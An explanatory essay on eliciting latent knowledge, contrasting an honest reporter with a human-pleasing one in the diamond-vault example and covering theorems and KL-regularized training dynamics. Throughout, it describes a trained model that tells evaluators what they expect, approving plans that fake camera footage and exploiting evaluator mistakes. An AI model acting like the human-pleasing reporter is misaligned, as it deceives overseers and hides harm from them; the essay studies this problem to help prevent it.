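Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. Nobody can supply those answers for the intricate plans, so the developers use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault. People can follow everything it does, and any tampering with the camera is obvious. They answer questions about these scenes, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Later, a stronger AI will run the vault and may tamper in ways that no human could detect. The developers hope the reporter will still answer honestly then. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already contains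 the information about what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

### How each reporter arrives at an answer

To compare possible reporters, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values once the variables pointing to it are known. They use this simple case because a training method meant to work for any predictor must also work for this one, though they don't think real networks or people are so tidy.

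The *honest reporter* translates the predictor's variables into the human's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The honest reporter finds the points that the diamond occupies and answers with whichever of the three descriptions fits them, regardless of how the scene looks on camera.

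The *human-pleasing reporter* takes only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who had seen them would conclude. Suppose this person initially thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the diamond stays put, a 4.9 percent chance of a theft that shows on camera, and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft hidden by a perfect fake. The predicted video shows the diamond, which rules out a visible theft. The person's estimate that the diamond is safe rises to 95/95.1, or about 99.9 percent, so the reporter answers "yes". It doesn't use the predictor's own estimate, which may be a 99 percent chance of theft because the predictor has modeled a flaw in the camera's memory that these actions exploit.

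Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator and the human-pleasing reporter the human simulator. Recent work on language models, such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), still uses these names.

An earlier essay by Christiano, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, expresses the two calculations as formulas. In simplified form, they are:

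honest answer = Answer(q, c(s′))

human-pleasing answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)))

Here q is the question and s′ is the state of the world as the model represents it. The map c translates that representation into human terms. O′(s′) is what the cameras and other sensors would show in that state, and O(s) is what a person would expect them to show if the world were in state s. P gives the probabilities the person would assign after seeing the observations, and Answer turns a representation, or a set of probabilities, into a reply.

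In the essay's example, a camera shows a cat. In one state there is a cat in the room, and in the other someone has hacked the camera. The map c distinguishes the two states, but the second formula maps both to a real cat because they produce the same video. The state s′ enters that formula only through O′(s′), just as a run affected the ratings of Lang and colleagues only through what the evaluator observed. The human-pleasing reporter must therefore give the same answer in any two situations that look alike to the evaluator.

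Christiano and colleagues also built a fully specified version of the example, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To say whether an object is at a certain place, the honest reporter looks for the matching pattern of cells. The human-pleasing reporter works out the block counts and then infers what a person would conclude from them.

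Five live cells can form a glider, which travels diagonally, or a "boat", which stays where it is. As long as the glider remains inside one block, both patterns give a count of five at every step, so the human-pleasing reporter must describe them identically. Once the glider crosses into the next block, the counts change and a person can tell that something moved. If the developers train only on these crossings, where people are sure of the answer, the honest and human-pleasing reporters can agree on every training question.

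### The scores in training and afterwards

Suppose the developers train the vault's reporter on 1,000 scenes, all of which people judge correctly. The stronger AI then produces another 1,000 scenes, 50 of which contain a theft that no human could detect. Assume the predictor is right about what happens in every scene.

| Scenes | Reporter | Answers that are correct | Answers the evaluator would mark correct |
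|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training | honest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training | human-pleasing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 later, 50 with hidden thefts | honest | 1,000 | 950 |
| 1,000 later, 50 with hidden thefts | human-pleasing | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reporters have a coverage tie because they give the same answer to every training question. Adding inputs can break such a tie, as the Kazakhstan question did. But if the developers add the later scenes and keep the same evaluator, the human-pleasing reporter scores 2,000 out of 2,000 and the honest one 1,950, so training favors the wrong reporter. The developers can't pick out the 50 thefts and exclude them, because people feel sure that the diamond is safe in those scenes.

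Being wrong in 5 percent of scenes can do more harm than the figure suggests, because the system uses the reporter to choose among plans. Suppose it finds 100 plans whose predicted video shows a safe diamond, of which 60 protect the diamond and 40 fake the video. An honest reporter would lead the owner to reject the 40 fakes, but a human-pleasing reporter would approve all 100, so the system might carry out any of them. If fooling a camera is easier than stopping a skilled thief, a longer search will raise the share of fakes among the approved plans.

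Many other reporters would also score 1,000 in training. One might answer correctly until the year 2022 and say "banana" from then on. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needlessly odd solutions to deal with them. The human-pleasing reporter is harder to dismiss because it follows one rule in every scene, the same reasoning people used to produce the training answers. If people made predictable mistakes in those answers, it would score higher than the honest reporter. If they made none, the two would tie, and Christiano and colleagues write of the standard training method, gradient descent, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find."

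### When is an honest answer also a true one?

The vault thought experiment is an informal argument. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a set of theorems and gives an example closer to current practice. Developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using the verdicts of a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model may learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they can give different answers later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

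A fact can be hidden from people even if they receive the same data as the model. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The operator can see every reading but can't interpret them, while the drone may have a good estimate of the shape and distance of the objects around it.

The theorems depend on a distinction between truth and honesty. Suppose that a question asks for the value of some variable Y, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the model considers most probable:

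Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

Pr_A is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world, and y is the answer it gives. An honest answer in this sense need not be confident. If the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to sunshine, 0.35 to cloud and 0.25 to rain, the honest answer is "sunshine", even though the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the sun not shining.

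An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or because he has a false belief about its source. For example, a soccer referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly report that a player was offside, he lacks the information to correct them and repeats the mistake in good faith. Another referee gets all the information he needs from linesmen who are never wrong, but he sincerely believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules them when they correctly report that a goal was onside.

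Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions that together exclude both cases. First, for each set of observations the model could receive, only one answer has any chance of being right. The referee with 99 percent accurate linesmen fails this condition. Second, the model must be capable enough, which Friedl and colleagues measure by how far its expected score falls short of the best possible score as circumstances vary. Under these conditions, the model's best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

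The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that a model that scores close to the maximum under a wide range of changes to its environment must have an accurate picture of that environment. Suppose each probability in the model's picture is within 0.3 of the correct value. If the observations determine the answer, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the model gives it at least 0.7 and gives any false answer at most 0.3. The model's best guess is therefore the true answer.

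The result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how probable different events are and the model's answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the score. It would not cover a system whose owner acts on its answers and then scores it on what happens next.

Theorem 4.1 matters for training because developers usually can't read a model's beliefs and so can't reward honesty directly. They can reward true answers to questions they can check, which amounts to rewarding honesty if the model is capable and well-informed. Friedl and colleagues point out that the incentive extends beyond such models. If an infallible video review scores the first referee after each match, he does best by saying what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

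Forecasting already has a method based on a similar idea, the *proper scoring rule*, which compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with the actual outcome and awards points so that honest probabilities earn the most on average. But developers can't apply the rule to a hidden fact, because they don't have the outcome. If they use the evaluator's verdict instead, the model earns the most by forecasting the verdict. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules encourage honesty where it is rewarded, whereas developers need a model that stays honest in use, when there may be no reward.

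### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues first prove a lemma for any kind of task. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The objectives *diverge* if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first. The lemma applies when training may produce any model that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the developers' intended objective and one that diverges from it. Training may then produce a model that pursues the unintended objective in new situations, with its abilities intact.

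The proof uses a model that pursues the second objective perfectly everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this model is also optimal for the intended objective in training, so training may produce it. Because the objectives diverge, it does very badly on the intended objective in some new situation.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility theorem, applies the lemma to question answering. It considers two objectives, one that gives a point for the answer that the model's evidence makes most likely and one that gives a point for the answer that the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, these answers are always the same there, so the environment is ambiguous between the two objectives. The objectives diverge wherever else the evaluator makes mistakes. By the lemma, training may produce the human-pleasing reporter, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation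 simulator because the evaluator need not be human.

In the vault, the objectives diverge in the 50 hidden thefts. The human-pleasing reporter is right about 95 percent of all the later scenes but wrong about every one of these thefts. The theorem requires only that such a situation be possible, not that it be common or ever come up once the model is in use.

Friedl and colleagues prove a different result, Theorem 5.1, for an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the model can learn. With such an evaluator, the human-pleasing reporter scores higher than the honest one.

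### What the theorem assumes

The argument assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside training but none in training. The first assumption is plausible, because an evaluator that never erred in any possible situation could answer every question developers might ask, so they would not need a reporter. The second is less plausible, since human raters and AI judges make many mistakes. But granting it to the developers shows that even perfect scoring of the training questions would not be enough to separate the honest reporter from the human-pleasing one.

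The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* among capable models, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one, whatever model it starts from. If the strategy is indifferent among all models that are optimal in training, the proof only has to show that the human-pleasing reporter is one of them.

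The theorem would not apply to developers who knew that their learning algorithm tended to find the honest reporter, or that their starting model was honest and training would leave it so, because their strategy would not be indifferent. Developers might also try to create a tendency toward the honest reporter by adding a penalty that is larger for the human-pleasing one. Friedl and colleagues describe only one non-indifferent strategy, which is to continue training until the model reaches a certain level of ability. This would exclude incapable models, but both reporters would pass.

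According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behavior can be certain to produce an honest model. This claim is broader than the theorem supports. A learning algorithm might always settle on the honest reporter because translating is easier for networks of a certain design than simulating a person. Its feedback would still depend only on behavior, yet it would produce an honest model every time. If the developers knew this, the theorem would not apply. If they didn't, the theorem would apply, but its conclusion that training "may" produce the wrong reporter would describe only their uncertainty, because the algorithm would never actually produce that reporter.

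So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on scores alone. Like the general argument about ties, it gives no probability that training will go wrong.

### When the model and the evaluator use different concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, and that the developers' questions refer to those variables unambiguously. An honest reporter then only has to report the most probable value of the variable it is asked about. If the model's picture contains no variable for "diamond", the probability in the definition of honesty doesn't exist, and neither the definition nor the theorems apply as they stand. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest extending their work with the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), which allows agents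 to disagree about the structure of the world.

The two reporters tie whether or not the model and the person use the same variables. Christiano and colleagues assumed from the start that the variables differ, so their honest reporter needs the map c. The human-pleasing reporter doesn't need c, because it works from observations, such as video, that the model and the person share. The honest reporter therefore has something extra to learn when the variables differ, and this could affect which reporter a network finds first.

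Translation also loses information. In an example from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the model tracks bacteria, but the human has no concept of them. The map c can convey that Alice is sick, but it drops all information about which bacteria live where. A perfectly honest reporter could therefore omit the detail that explains what is about to happen. The essay tentatively concludes that this is tolerable because events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand.

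Sometimes it isn't clear what the honest answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that explains flu by viruses, while the people questioning it believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it seems reasonable for the model to report miasma, since the word refers to whatever actually causes illness to spread this way. If someone poisoned the guests, "miasma" is the wrong answer, though the people would still give it. Christiano and colleagues limit their aims to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They admit that they can't say precisely what a translation from the model's concepts to the people's should do, or even why one should exist.

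In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different underlying variables. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium, for example, has two properties: measurements of any one part of the gas are enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one part reveal nothing more about another. When one agent's variable has both properties, the other agent's variables must also determine its value, provided that they fully account for how the observations are connected. They also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee this, and that variables with both properties don't always exist.

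Hidden facts are a difficult case for this guarantee. If the observations are two stretches of camera footage and neither shows whether the diamond is real, then "the diamond is real" lacks the first property. Tests by two independent jewelers might supply it, if the person and the model would predict the same test results. A translation may also exist without a guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people and neural networks already share many concepts, including the fact that researchers can interpret a lot of structure inside today's networks. Christiano and colleagues also thought language models might think mostly in human concepts, but they worried that more capable models would become harder to understand.

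## How does the starting model decide between equally scored outputs?

The two reporters in the vault had a coverage tie. In a blindness tie, the tied policies give different answers in training, and the starting model's probabilities for those answers strongly influence which one training favors.

Suppose a model sees a photo of a poisonous mushroom and has to say whether it is poisonous, and why. The model gets the correct answer from the color of the gills, but it can also cite the ring on the stem, which raters know from field guides. Both features are visible in the photo, and raters can't see which one the model relied on, so they give either explanation a score of 1. A reply that calls the mushroom edible scores 0. Before the scored training begins, the model cites the gills with probability 0.30, cites the ring with probability 0.20 and calls the mushroom edible with probability 0.50.

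Every mix of the two reasons ties for the top score, so the mix that training produces depends on the starting probabilities and the rule for updating them.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to the objective, with the model as it stood before the scored training as the reference model. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

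KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum goes over all outputs y to one input, π_ref is the reference model, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the policy still matches the reference model. It is log(1/0.30), or about 1.20, for a policy that always gives the real reason, and log(1/0.20), or about 1.61, for one that always gives the popular reason.

Training with the penalty tries to maximize

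expected score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy step by step. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. The benefit of adding a little probability must therefore be the same for every output:

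r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that each probability equals the right-hand side divided by its total over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only one policy satisfies this formula, so the penalty removes the tie between whole policies.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives

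π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the scores are equal, the last factor is exp(0), which is 1, so the real reason and the popular reason keep their starting ratio of 3:2 at the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty doesn't make rare outputs more likely relative to common ones with the same score, even though it leaves the policy freer to move. If the reference model gives one good explanation a thousand times as often as another with the same score, so does the optimal policy, whatever the penalty's strength β. They conclude that a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the problem that developers set, even if the optimizer works perfectly.

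With a different reference, the same scores lead to a different result. Some developers use an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across outputs. This bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference makes every output equally likely. With that reference, the two reasons would end up with the same probability.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with pass/fail scores, the optimum of the penalized objective is the reference model itself if all the outputs it can give pass, or if none do. If all pass, moving away from the reference model incurs a penalty without improving the score. If none pass, the policy could improve its score only by trying an output to which the reference model gives zero probability, which would incur an infinite penalty. So if the reference model never gave its real reason, this training could not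 introduce it. In practice, language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so the real reason would be very rare rather than impossible.

### The filtered model

In the mushroom example, the KL optimum with β = 1 assigns probabilities of about 0.44 to the real reason, 0.29 to the popular reason and 0.27 to the wrong answer. With β = 0.2, these probabilities are about 0.596, 0.397 and 0.007. As β approaches zero, they approach 0.60, 0.40 and 0.

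Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model*. One could imitate it without training by sampling answers from the reference model and discarding those that fail. In the earlier five-output example, the filtered model was the perfect policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that always passes. For the mushroom question, that divergence is log(1/0.50), or about 0.69, compared with 1.20 for a policy that always gives the real reason.

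For any positive β, the filtered model beats every other perfect policy, but the margin can be small. If β is 0.01, it beats the policy that always gives the real reason by 0.01 × (1.20 − 0.69), or about 0.005. A policy could gain as much by passing half a percentage point more often.

### Why a limited model may settle on a single output

Such a small margin matters if a network can't represent the filtered model exactly. Matching the filtered model is much harder than always giving one memorized passing answer. A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time, so it would have to adjust the probability of each token by the chance that the reference model would then finish with a passing answer. For a mathematical proof, this would mean calculating halfway through how likely each possible next step is to lead to a passing proof.

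Suppose a network can keep the two mushroom explanations in the ratio 3:2 only if it still gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. It can also learn to give the real reason every time. With β = 0.1, the mixed policy has the higher penalized score, at 0.926 against 0.880. With β = 0.01, the single-answer policy scores higher, at 0.988 against 0.984, because under the weaker penalty, eliminating the wrong answers raises the score more than keeping both explanations does.

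Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible strings pass. The starting model produces a passing string about 35 percent of the time. The trained model is more limited because it chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. It can't use the first symbol when choosing the last, but it can still pass reliably by repeating one symbol.

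With β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the strings 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49 percent to the other six passing strings. The limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by failing more often. When β is small, those failures lower the training objective more than the closer match raises it.

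Dymetman expects the same pressure in language models, but as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The starting model can still influence which single answer the trained model ends up giving. In the mushroom example, always giving the real reason incurs a smaller penalty than always giving the popular one, because the real reason was more likely under the starting model.

### Training without a penalty

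Some developers leave out the KL penalty, especially when they train models to reason at length. Training then optimizes only the scores, but the starting probabilities still affect the result because they influence the size of each update.

In the simplest case, the model stores an adjustable number z_i, called a *logit*, for each output i. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

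p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Let p_i be the probability that the policy produces output i, and let a_i be that output's score minus the policy's current average score. *Policy gradient* training changes the logits in the direction that increases the average score fastest. For a softmax policy, logit i changes at the rate p_i · a_i. The factor p_i appears because an output's score affects training only when the model produces that output.

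The logarithm of p_i/p_j equals z_i − z_j, so

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

This equation explains the growing leads that Sinha and colleagues describe. It applies to *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and exact gradients.

At the start of the mushroom example, the average score is 0.50. The two explanations each score 0.50 above it, and the wrong answer scores 0.50 below it. Multiplying each difference by the output's probability gives 0.15 for the real reason, 0.10 for the popular reason and −0.25 for the wrong answer. Both explanations gain on the wrong answer, but the real reason also gains on the popular one. The ratio of the real reason's probability to the popular reason's starts at 1.5 and initially grows at 5 percent per unit of training time.

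Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) that, under gradient flow, if one of two top-scoring options starts ahead, its ratio to the other strictly increases, provided that at least one more option scores lower. If all options scored the same, every a_i would be zero and the ratio would not change. The lower-scoring option therefore widens the leading option's lead, even though it has nothing to do with the difference between the top two.

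Sinha and colleagues write that their equation also holds with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, as long as the objective remains expected score. But adding either one changes the objective, so the proof doesn't cover that case. With a KL penalty, one has to replace each score r_i with a penalized score:

r_i − β · log(p_i / π_ref,i)

At the first step, the policy equals the reference model and the penalty is zero, so the real reason pulls ahead as before. Once its lead exceeds 3:2, its penalized score is lower than that of the popular reason. This difference grows with the lead until it reverses the drift. With exact updates, the policy converges to the KL optimum, where all the penalized scores are equal. If β is small, the correction is weak, and training may stop long before the policy reaches that optimum.

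### The same scores, two different results

Another method, *natural policy gradient*, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. In the simple softmax case, this removes the factor p_i, so each logit changes in proportion to a_i alone. Two outputs with equal scores get equal changes, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Natural policy gradient uses no penalty, but it passes through the same policies that are optimal under a KL penalty as β decreases from a large value.

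The table shows the results for the mushroom question at four stages of training. Each pair of numbers gives the probability of the real reason, then the probability of the popular reason.

| Wrong answer | KL optimum or natural policy gradient | Plain gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.59, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.07 |

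When the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent of replies, the popular reason still accounts for about two in five replies under the first rule, but only about one in six under plain gradient flow. The evaluator, the starting model and the average score are the same in both cases.

Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse under plain gradient flow as inevitable. In this example, the probability of the real reason does approach 1, but more and more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the average score nears its maximum. Reducing the probability of the wrong answer from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes more than seven times as long as reducing it from 50 percent to 1 percent. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end while both explanations still have substantial probability.

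The choice depends on the total probability of each kind of answer, summed over all the ways of giving it. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used an entropy bonus and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that subtracts the group's average score. The agent found both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100 percent of the time. If all 42 paths had been equally likely at first, the filtered model would have gone to the other end point one time in six.

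Explanations could behave similarly. If the model can describe the ring on the stem in dozens of ways but the gills in only a few, it may start out more likely to give the popular reason, the ring, even though no single wording of it is especially likely.

### Chance in small batches

In practice, developers have to estimate the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, and the less likely of two tied outputs may by chance appear more often in that sample.

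Suppose the starting model gives four answers to the mushroom question, and training uses their average score as the baseline. There is about a 25 percent chance that the popular reason appears more often than the real one and that at least one answer is wrong. In that case, the first update favors the popular reason, even though the starting model was less likely to give it than the real one. With 256 answers, the chance of this is only about 1 percent.

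An early accident of this kind can last, as it did when Lochab and colleagues gave their three passing outputs equal starting probabilities. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated this with three outputs, two of which shared the top score and started each run equally likely. Those two would have stayed equal under exact gradient flow, but with sampled updates, individual runs ended with very different mixtures of them. The results varied more with small batches and large steps than with large batches and small steps, which follow the exact gradient more closely. Geodesic cautions that such toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

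A KL penalty can in principle reverse a chance shift toward some of the equally scored answers, because the optimum doesn't depend on which answers were sampled first. Without the penalty, the scores don't push the model back toward its original balance.

### Does training favor variety?

One theorem may seem to contradict this. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) study a method in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. They prove that, with high probability, a simple version of this method, with no penalty or bonus to encourage variety, stays close to the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which gives equal probability to all the best actions in each situation.

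Here "close" means within a fixed KL divergence. Writing π̄ for the highest-entropy optimal policy and π for the policy at any point in training, the bound is

KL(π̄ ‖ π) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

averaged over the situations that π̄ visits. The number of actions is k, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The divergence would be infinite if the policy completely abandoned one of the best actions, so the theorem rules that out.

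The bound still allows a strong preference. With three possible actions, it is at least ln 3 + 1, or about 2.10. If two of the three are equally good, a policy could give one of them a probability of just 0.4 percent and stay within the bound. A larger γ loosens the bound further.

The theorem and the equation for plain gradient flow are consistent because they describe different updates. Hu and colleagues' actor adds the critic's estimates directly to its logits. With a separate logit for each action in each situation, this update is the same as natural policy gradient, which keeps the probabilities of tied actions in their original ratio.

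The actor also starts with all its weights at zero, so every action is equally likely at first, which gives the ln k in the bound. For a different starting policy, the derivation replaces ln k with that policy's divergence from π̄. If the critic's estimates were exact and the two mushroom explanations started with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, the same update would keep their ratio at 3:2. Pretraining leaves a language model with strong preferences among its possible answers, so the theorem gives little reason to expect equally scored answers to be equally likely after scored training.

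### How well do the formulas describe real networks?

Fan notes that GRPO and other common algorithms optimize only approximations of the penalized objective. A real network also computes the probabilities of all its answers from shared weights, not from a separate logit for each complete answer, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured these side effects for a language model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. They estimated how much a small update favoring one solution would raise or lower the probability of another. Solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other. This gives some support for treating all the wordings of one explanation as a single output,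 as the mushroom example does, although methods of solving a problem may differ from reasons for an answer.

Huang and colleagues also trained models from two families with five recipes, two of which penalized moving away from a reference. In all five, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. They attribute this to the policy concentrating on a single solution method.

These results are compatible with the finding that a KL penalty preserves the ratio between tied outputs. The theorem about penalized training says that the policy concentrates when the best method's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough margin, compared with β. Two methods with the same expected score have no such margin, so the theorem does not apply to them. Methods of solving mathematics problems probably rarely tie exactly, since one usually works a little more often than another.

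### Inputs outside the training set

The formulas describe only how training changes output probabilities on training inputs, so they do not resolve a coverage tie. Developers normally calculate the KL penalty on those inputs too, so a photo outside the training set adds nothing to the penalty.

If a model stored separate logits for every input, the scored training wouldn't change its answers about unseen photos. A neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training it on mushrooms may change how it explains its answers about berries. Barzdukas and colleagues extend the gradient-flow equation to this case by assuming that the model is a mixture of a few complete policies, each with fixed behavior on old and new inputs. Among the policies that tie for the top score in training, the one that starts with the most weight then increases its lead, and the model increasingly follows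 it on new inputs too. Without that assumption, the starting probabilities on the training inputs aren't enough to predict the model's behavior on other inputs, because that behavior also depends on which kinds of computation the network learns most easily.

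## What happens when the scores are almost equal?

Exact ties are rare outside pass/fail checking, so there is nearly always some difference in score for training to follow. One might object that the argument about ties therefore matters little in practice.

Even a tiny difference in scores gives training a direction, but it may be too small to outweigh the starting model's existing tendencies. The difference may also come from an evaluator's mistake rather than from anything the developers care about.

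### Small changes in the score, large changes in the best policy

Suppose two answers to a question both score 0.800 and no other answer scores higher. Every mix of the two is then optimal. If the developers retrain the reward model and one of the two now scores 0.801 while the other still scores 0.800, the only optimal policy is to give the higher-scoring answer every time.

Xu proves a general version of this. If no individual reward changes by more than ε, the highest total reward that a policy can earn changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ again sets how much later rewards count. For a chatbot that gives one answer per episode, the limit is ε. The change in the best policy has no such limit. If a rule divides the probability equally among m tied answers, an arbitrarily small change in reward can leave only one of them optimal. A fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability then moves to that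 answer, or half when two answers are tied and 90 percent when ten are.

Near-ties are almost as fragile as exact ties. If two answers score 0.800 and 0.801, raising the lower score by 0.002 reverses their order. Choosing the wrong one loses only 0.001 in score, but if one answer is honest and the other isn't, the harm may be far out of proportion to that loss.

An entropy bonus removes these jumps. Xu shows that if the bonus has weight α and rewards change by at most ε, the fraction of probability that moves is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). With one answer per episode, changing the scores by 0.01 can move at most 5 percent of the probability when α = 0.1, and at most 50 percent when α = 0.01. However, the bonus also makes the policy keep giving answers that score lower. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.8, the optimal policy with α = 0.1 still gives the wrong answer about 12 percent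 of the time.

Xu also tested how sensitive a large model is to changes in its rewards. The 72-billion-parameter model, which handles text and images, trained on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two versions that differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model got considerably different results on a range of safety and human-values tests. A third version, which left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, also differed considerably from the first. These results fit the theory, but each condition had only one model, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the shift.

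### When does a small advantage outweigh the starting model?

A KL penalty also smooths out the jumps, but it pulls the policy towards the reference model's probabilities instead of towards equal ones. Suppose that, for some question, the reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.9 and a pleasing but dishonest one with probability 0.1. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio by the exponential of the score difference divided by β. If the pleasing answer scores higher by Δ, then

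π*(pleasing) / π*(honest) = (1/9) · exp(Δ/β)

The two answers are equally likely when Δ = β · ln 9, which is about 0.22 for β = 0.1. The pleasing answer is more common only above this threshold, and it reaches 90 percent when its advantage is twice as large, about 0.44.

The table shows how often the KL-optimal policy gives the pleasing answer.

| Score advantage of the pleasing answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
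|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 69% | over 99.9% |

An advantage of 0.05 makes little difference under the stronger penalty but almost completely reverses the outcome under the weaker one. Weakening the penalty lets the model learn more from the evaluator, including from smaller biases in the scores.

A more honest starting model raises the threshold, but only slowly. If the reference model gives the honest answer 99 percent of the time and the pleasing one 1 percent, the threshold is β · ln 99, or about 0.46 with β = 0.1. Cutting the pleasing answer's starting probability from 10 percent to 1 percent about doubles the score advantage it needs.

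Training without a penalty has no such threshold. A policy with any lasting advantage eventually wins, though a smaller advantage takes longer. Suppose the model is a mixture of complete policies, as Barzdukas and colleagues assumed. In this example, an honest reporter starts with a weight of 0.9 and a human-pleasing one with a weight of 0.1. Let g be the human-pleasing reporter's advantage in expected score. Under plain gradient flow, the two reach equal weight after about 6.6/g units of training time. An advantage of 0.2 takes about 33 units, and an advantage of 0.02 takes about 330. A short run could therefore end with the honest reporter still dominant, even though the human-pleasing one would have replaced it in a longer run on the same scores.

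### Which way do evaluator mistakes push?

Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones, which a model can learn. The two kinds of mistake affect the honest and human-pleasing reporters differently.

Suppose an engineer judges whether 1,000 pieces of code are correct and gets 50 wrong. A model earns a point each time its verdict matches the engineer's. If the mistakes are random slips, the human-pleasing reporter can't predict them. Its best prediction of the engineer's verdict is always the true verdict, so both reporters give the same 1,000 answers, and the mistakes lower each score by 50 points, to 950.

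This assumes that the model can't memorize the slips. If developers reuse the same 1,000 pieces of code many times with the same verdicts, a large network may learn which ones the engineer got wrong. But memorizing the slips helps only on those pieces, because random slips follow no rule that the network could apply to new code.

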